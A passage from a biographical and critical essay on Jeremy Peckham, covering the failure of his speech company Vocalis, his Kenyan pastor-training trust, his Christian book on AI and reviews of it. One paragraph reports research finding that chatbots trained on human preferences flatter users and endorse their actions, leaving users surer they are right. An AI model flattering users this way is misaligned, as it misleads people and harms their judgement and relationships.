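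The buyer, netdecisions, wanted Vocalis's customers and staff. It was the largest shareholder in Fluency Voice Technology, another speech company, and planned to combine the two businesses. Speech Technology's *Fluency Voice Technology to Acquire Vocalis Limited* puts the combined workforce at over 80 people in Britain, the United States and India. Powergen and the Chelsea Building Society were among the clients Fluency most wanted. Vocalis's systems were still working, and Cope expected no disruption for their users.

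In Accountancy Age's *Voice-driven software firm sold to rival*, Paul Davis, one of the administrators, blamed the failure on the business's need for a lot of capital, its trouble turning prospects into clients, and overheads larger than its sales. His explanation also fits the losses Vocalis made in the good years. The general slump in technology certainly hurt too, but investors were returning to the sector by the time Vocalis failed. SystemHouse's *Acquisition Indigestion and the Holway Test* (2003), an issue of a newsletter on the British software industry, shows that its index of the sector's shares had risen 70% in the previous four months.

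### The £760m valuation and the £23m of losses

Cope reported that the shares had peaked at £5.46, "valuing the company at £760m". That valuation is almost certainly too high. It implies about 139 million shares, which would have been worth £1.56m at the final price of 1.12p, close to the £1.5m or so at which SystemHouse valued the company in August 2003. The £760m therefore seems to be the peak price, which probably dates from the boom around 2000, multiplied by the number of shares in 2003, after Vocalis had issued many more.

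Vocalis's true peak value can be roughly estimated at £200m to £230m, which is still very high for a business whose first profit was £32,000. SystemHouse's index starts every company at 1,000 on its issue price, and Vocalis stood at about 12, so its shares must have started at around 93p. A company worth £25m at that price has about 27 million shares, and the 1999 issue would have added perhaps 10 to 15 million more.

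Cope's other large figure, cumulative losses of £23m, matters more for judging Peckham. The known results for the three years to March 1998 add up to a loss of about £3m, and Vocalis lost another £1.1m the following year. That leaves about £19m. Some of it may date from 1993 to 1995, for which no accounts are known, but a company with sales of about £0.5m in 1995–96 is unlikely to have lost much of that sum before then. Most of the losses therefore came after Halle took over. At the end of Peckham's tenure, Vocalis had working products and rising sales, but it also depended on large, uncertain orders, and his successors never overcame that dependence.

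### Later companies

Peckham went on working in technology businesses. According to his biography on ElevenReader, he has helped to establish several high-tech companies over 25 years, as founder and interim chief executive, chairman or non-executive director. The biography doesn't name these companies, so readers can check his description of himself as an entrepreneur only against Vocalis's products and accounts.

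## Church leadership, Christian writing and the use he makes of his career

Peckham served for many years as a deacon and an elder at Eden Baptist Church in Cambridge, according to FOCLOnline. These were lay offices, so he helped to lead the congregation without being its paid minister. FOCLOnline's note is undated, but it mentions 15 years of helping to set up companies, while the version printed with his 2021 book has 25, so the note probably dates from around 2010. His years in these offices must therefore have overlapped with his time at Vocalis, his later company posts, or both. By 2024 he had moved to another church, where he taught the Bible and helped in the "tech team", according to the author's note in Christ Over All's *Imitating Christ in an Age of AI*.

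### A trust for training pastors in Kenya

Peckham chairs the Fraser Peckham Trust, a charity whose objects include training Christian workers, relieving poverty and presenting Christian faith and values "through the public media". The Charity Commission's register entry *The Fraser Peckham Trust* dates the declaration of trust to 5 March 1998 and the registration to 30 March. Charles Halle had taken over as chief executive of Vocalis only weeks before. Peckham may have had more free time by then, or money from the flotation, but no known document links the change of chief executive to the trust's creation.

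The trust's main project is Africa Rural Trainers. UFM, a British mission agency, dates its start to 2008, while Peckham's own note gives 2009. Both may be right, since the trust did its research before it launched the courses. In 2008 it recruited Anthony Wainaina to research the training available to rural pastors in Kenya. He found that residential colleges cost more than the pastors could pay, required school certificates they did not have, and took them away from their families and congregations. Most of the pastors also had to farm, because their churches could not support them.

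The trust therefore sent teachers to the pastors. Each group meets near home for one week a month over three years and works through 36 modules. The first three centres produced 128 graduates in 2013. Eight more centres followed, and another 175 pastors graduated in April 2017. UFM's account comes from a worker who writes the course manuals, and the pastors she quotes are grateful. It is good evidence that the courses ran and people finished them, but it does not measure any change in the churches.

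The trust is small. It spent £1,140 in the year to August 2020, £1,520 in the next, and about £249,000 over the following three years. Spending may have been low in the first two years because the courses paused during the pandemic or because other donors paid for them. FOCLOnline describes the training as sustainable "through business engagement", which is the clearest link between Peckham's commercial career and his church work.

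### From a conference talk to a book

In 2019 Peckham gave a talk, "Masters or Slaves? AI and the Future of Civilisation", at the European Leadership Forum, an annual meeting of evangelical leaders. *How is AI already impacting us?* (2019) is a recording of him answering questions about the talk on 20 May. The Christian publisher IVP published his book *Masters or Slaves? AI and the Future of Humanity* on 21 January 2021. An unabridged audiobook followed on 28 October 2025.

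The book came out almost two years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so the audiobook gave new listeners an argument about face recognition, digital assistants and self-driving cars. Peckham gives his views on chatbots in the articles he has written since 2023.

### The argument of *Masters or Slaves?*

Peckham starts with technology in general, arguing that designers build their own aims into a tool and that the tool then changes the people who use it. He therefore rejects the view of many people, including many Christians, that a tool is neutral and only its use can be good or bad. Peckham (2024), in *Is ChatGPT really your friend?*, gives the clock as an example. People once got up at dawn and ate when they were hungry, but the clock gradually led Western societies to run their lives by schedule and to prize efficiency.

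On Peckham's reading of Genesis, God made people in his own image. Theologians have understood this in three ways, and Peckham accepts all three in *Made in His image*. People share some of God's attributes, such as moral freedom and the ability to reason. Their task is to look after creation as God's representatives. God also made them for relationships with him and with each other. Peckham does not think that sin destroyed this image, but he thinks people can reflect it well or badly.

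Peckham argues that AI threatens these capacities. Because it is convenient, people hand over to it things they used to do themselves, such as weighing a decision or listening to a friend, and they get worse at them with less practice. They may also feel less responsible for the results, but Peckham holds that they remain fully responsible, since a machine that cannot think or will anything cannot take on moral responsibility. He cites a Canadian airline that had to honour its chatbot's answer after it gave a passenger the wrong policy on bereavement travel.

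Peckham argues that a person who values convenience above reflecting God's character has made convenience an idol. In *Masters or Slaves?* (2021), he therefore asks individuals and society to set limits on AI. The book covers six areas: decisions left to supposedly unbiased machines, relationships with chatbots and digital assistants, freedom and privacy under surveillance, moral responsibility for autonomous machines, the dignity of work, and people's sense of reality in games and virtual worlds.

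Peckham does not want Christians to avoid AI altogether. He places its uses on a spectrum of risk. Unlocking a phone by face recognition is harmless because the owner chooses to do it, but people in a crowd have no choice when the state uses the same technique to watch them. His list of good uses, published by Christ Over All, includes surgical robots, mine clearance, fraud detection, drug discovery and prosthetics. His general rule is that AI should extend what people can do without replacing them.

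The weakest part of the argument is the claim that convenience weakens people, a factual claim that may be true of one use and false of another. Peckham concedes that every tool takes something away. A telescope, for example, narrows the field of view, and hardly anyone minds. He asks readers to weigh what they gain against what they lose but doesn't explain how. The rule about extending and replacing is also hard to apply. He approves of AI that checks a programmer's code but would prefer it not to write the code. Yet compilers have for decades produced the machine instructions that programmers once wrote by hand, and few people think programmers are less human for it.

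The theology matters most at the last step of the argument. A reader who doesn't believe in God could accept that chatbots make people worse listeners and want limits for that reason, but calling that loss a sin requires the religious premise.

### A framework for engineers

In March 2024 Peckham wrote for a very different audience in *Computer*, a magazine of the engineering body IEEE. *An AI Harms and Governance Framework for Trustworthy AI* (Peckham, 2024) starts from the complaint that many organisations' guidelines for trustworthy AI define their terms too loosely for people to apply them. For example, a bank might promise a "fair" lending system without saying whether that means approving the same share of applicants from every group or making equally few mistakes about each. A developer could build either system and claim to have kept the promise.

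According to the abstract, Peckham's remedy is a framework of harms and governance for assessing AI systems, and how organisations deploy them, more precisely. Recogniser Sensitivity Analysis, which he and Knight had developed at Logica, similarly replaced a vague overall judgement with separate, defined properties.

Later the same month, in *Is ChatGPT really your friend?*, Peckham asked Christian readers whether a tool was helping them to become more like Christ. The *Computer* abstract uses a set of "trustworthiness objectives", which a developer of any religion or none could adopt, and does not appeal to the image of God. The two cases are compatible, but the Christian articles leave judgement largely to users' consciences, with questions such as whether they could live without the device. The framework is for people who assess and deploy systems and need criteria that a colleague could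 check.

### His views since ChatGPT

Peckham's first long response to ChatGPT was a series of three articles for Affinity, a British network of evangelical churches. In the first article, *Chat GPT* (Peckham, 2023), he describes such systems as "stochastic parrots", statistical machines that produce text based on what people have already written. He thinks they have no intelligence and does not expect any AI ever to have it.

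He takes his main reason from Erik Larson's book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. Human reasoning uses deduction, induction and abduction, which is the leap to a likely explanation, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis. Peckham argues that nobody can program abduction because nobody has a theory of it. This might show that nobody could build abduction by hand, but it does not rule out a system that learns it. Engineers do not write a language model's abilities into it one by one, and a model could pick up an ability from examples without anyone having a theory of it.

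Peckham reports that 18 generative models gave truthful answers only 25% of the time on average. His source is the AI Index report of March 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the product he was writing about, eight months later, so the figure cannot describe it.

In *AI, humanity and Christian ministry*, a 2023 article for the Jubilee Centre, a Christian research charity, Peckham writes that he worries most that people will think the algorithms are clever. Human relationships are the only model people have for dealing with something that talks, so they will tend to treat it as a person and trust it. That danger would remain, and might well grow, if the machines did become intelligent.

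In 2023 Peckham warned that Britain's Online Safety Bill would lead platforms to remove lawful opinions, including some Christian views on gender, and could allow the state to monitor private messages. In 2024 he complained that the new AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States focused too much on imagined future risks and too little on present ones such as biased data and loss of privacy. He treated AI companies' warnings of existential risk as a successful attempt to set the agenda, but offered no evidence that the people giving them were insincere.

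Peckham's latest known article, *Children and AI*, appeared on 17 June 2026. Peckham (2026) argues that companies design chatbots, like social media, to become a habit, and that this harms children's learning and relationships. He now complains that the British government is "slow and reluctant to regulate". This is compatible with his 2023 attack on the Online Safety Bill, because he was objecting then to the filtering of what people say, whereas his concern now is how the product is designed.

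Much of the new article concerns sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Peckham explains that after the first stage of training, developers have people choose between the model's answers, and that people often prefer the flattering one. He cites Cheng and colleagues, who found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. People who talked to a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel, yet they rated the model more highly.

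This is better evidence than Peckham had in 2023, because the researchers studied the chatbot's effects on its users. Some of his other evidence is weaker. He cites a trial in which heavier chatbot users were lonelier, but lonely people may use chatbots more. He prefers handwriting to typing partly because a study recorded stronger brain connectivity during handwriting, which is not a measure of what children learned. When a school principal in Buenos Aires told him that pupils rush for their phones at the final bell, the two concluded that the children had withdrawal symptoms, though children who just like their phones would do the same.

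He asks parents to look at their own phone habits before they correct their children's, and he does not want families to give up technology.

### How the biographies describe his career

Peckham's biographies describe the same career in different ways, depending on the date and the audience:

| Biography | Field named | SUNDIAL | Flotation | Church work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCLOnline, probably about 2010 | Speech recognition | No | Yes | Yes |
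| Note to *Masters or Slaves?*, 2021 | Artificial intelligence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jubilee Centre article, 2023 | Artificial intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christ Over All, 2024 | Artificial intelligence | No | No | Yes |

The biggest change is in what his field is called. In the early note he founded "his own speech recognition company", while in the note to the book that company was based on "the AI technology developed at Logica". The page for his 2019 question session already places much of his career in AI, so he or his hosts had adopted the new wording by about the time he began speaking about AI.

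The new label is accurate, since speech recognition and language understanding are both branches of AI. But it may have misled readers in 2021 who took "AI" to mean large neural networks, because SUNDIAL used hidden Markov models and handwritten grammars.

The three biographies that mention Vocalis's 1996 flotation call it successful, but none mentions that the company collapsed in 2003. Peckham had probably given up control five years before the collapse, so he had some reason to end the story in 1996. Still, readers who know only about the flotation will think better of his business record than those who also know the accounts.

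The endorsements in the publisher's listing for Peckham also draw on his career. Bruce Little, a philosopher at a Baptist seminary in North Carolina, calls him "an expert", and Norman Fraser calls him "a domain expert". Fraser is almost certainly Peckham's former colleague from SUNDIAL and Vocalis, so he was well placed to judge Peckham's technical knowledge but was not independent. The other three endorsers, two pastors and the Brussels representative of the European Evangelical Alliance, were better qualified to judge the book's theology than its engineering.

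In his articles since 2023, Peckham seldom bases his arguments on the work that earned him these credentials. His evidence comes mostly from other people's surveys, court cases and books, and his anecdotes tend to come from talks and travel. When he contrasts Western and African attitudes to time, he mentions having worked in both cultures. In 2026 he described a boy at Reading School who asked whether AI has a personality, "because it's always happy to see me". SUNDIAL and Vocalis appear in the author's notes rather than in the arguments. In *Masters or Slaves*, a 74-minute podcast interview (Peckham, Cochrane and Schrock, 2024), his background takes up about five minutes near the start, before the discussion moves to neutrality and the image of God.

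The clearest exception is in the book's chapter on neutrality, which Christ Over All (2024), an American theological site, republished on 13 May 2024. In *An Excerpt from Jeremy Peckham's Masters or Slaves?* he writes that "technologists, including myself," have tended to call technology neutral. He adds that this suited both them and the companies selling it, because it freed them from moral responsibility for what they invented. He is now "much less convinced". His career is relevant to the argument here because he is admitting that he once held this convenient belief himself. His testimony is useful evidence of how engineers think, although it cannot show that the belief was false.

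### What reviewers made of the book

Eddy Wu, an IT operations manager and doctoral student at Little's seminary, wrote the fullest known review of the book, in *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith* (2021). He counts Peckham's technical background as a strength because many Christians who discuss AI lack such training. He finds the book technically stronger than two others for the same readers, Jason Thacker's *The Age of AI* and John Lennox's *2084*. He bases this mainly on Peckham's career, and he would have liked more detail about particular AI technologies.

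Wu is less satisfied with the philosophy. Peckham rests much of his case on free choice but does not work through the main positions on free will. He also describes the effects of AI without settling what AI is. This is a serious gap because Peckham denies that machines have any moral responsibility, and that claim depends on what kind of thing a machine is. Wu also finds the chapter on video games dated. He thinks it repeats familiar Christian objections and leaves out the variety of games and the communities players form around them.

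Eric Stoddart (2022), of the University of St Andrews, wrote a three-page review of the book in the *International Journal for the Study of the Christian Church*. The university's catalogue lists privacy, surveillance and Big Data among the review's keywords, so he probably paid particular attention to Peckham's case against surveillance by the state and large technology companies. The catalogue entry does not include his verdict.

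The audiobook's retail page attributes a glowing tribute to *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith*, but the words come from Little's endorsement. Wu's review in that journal called the book "a welcome addition" to Christian writing on AI. There is no known reply from Peckham to either reviewer, but his first Affinity article does begin with what AI is, as Wu had wanted.
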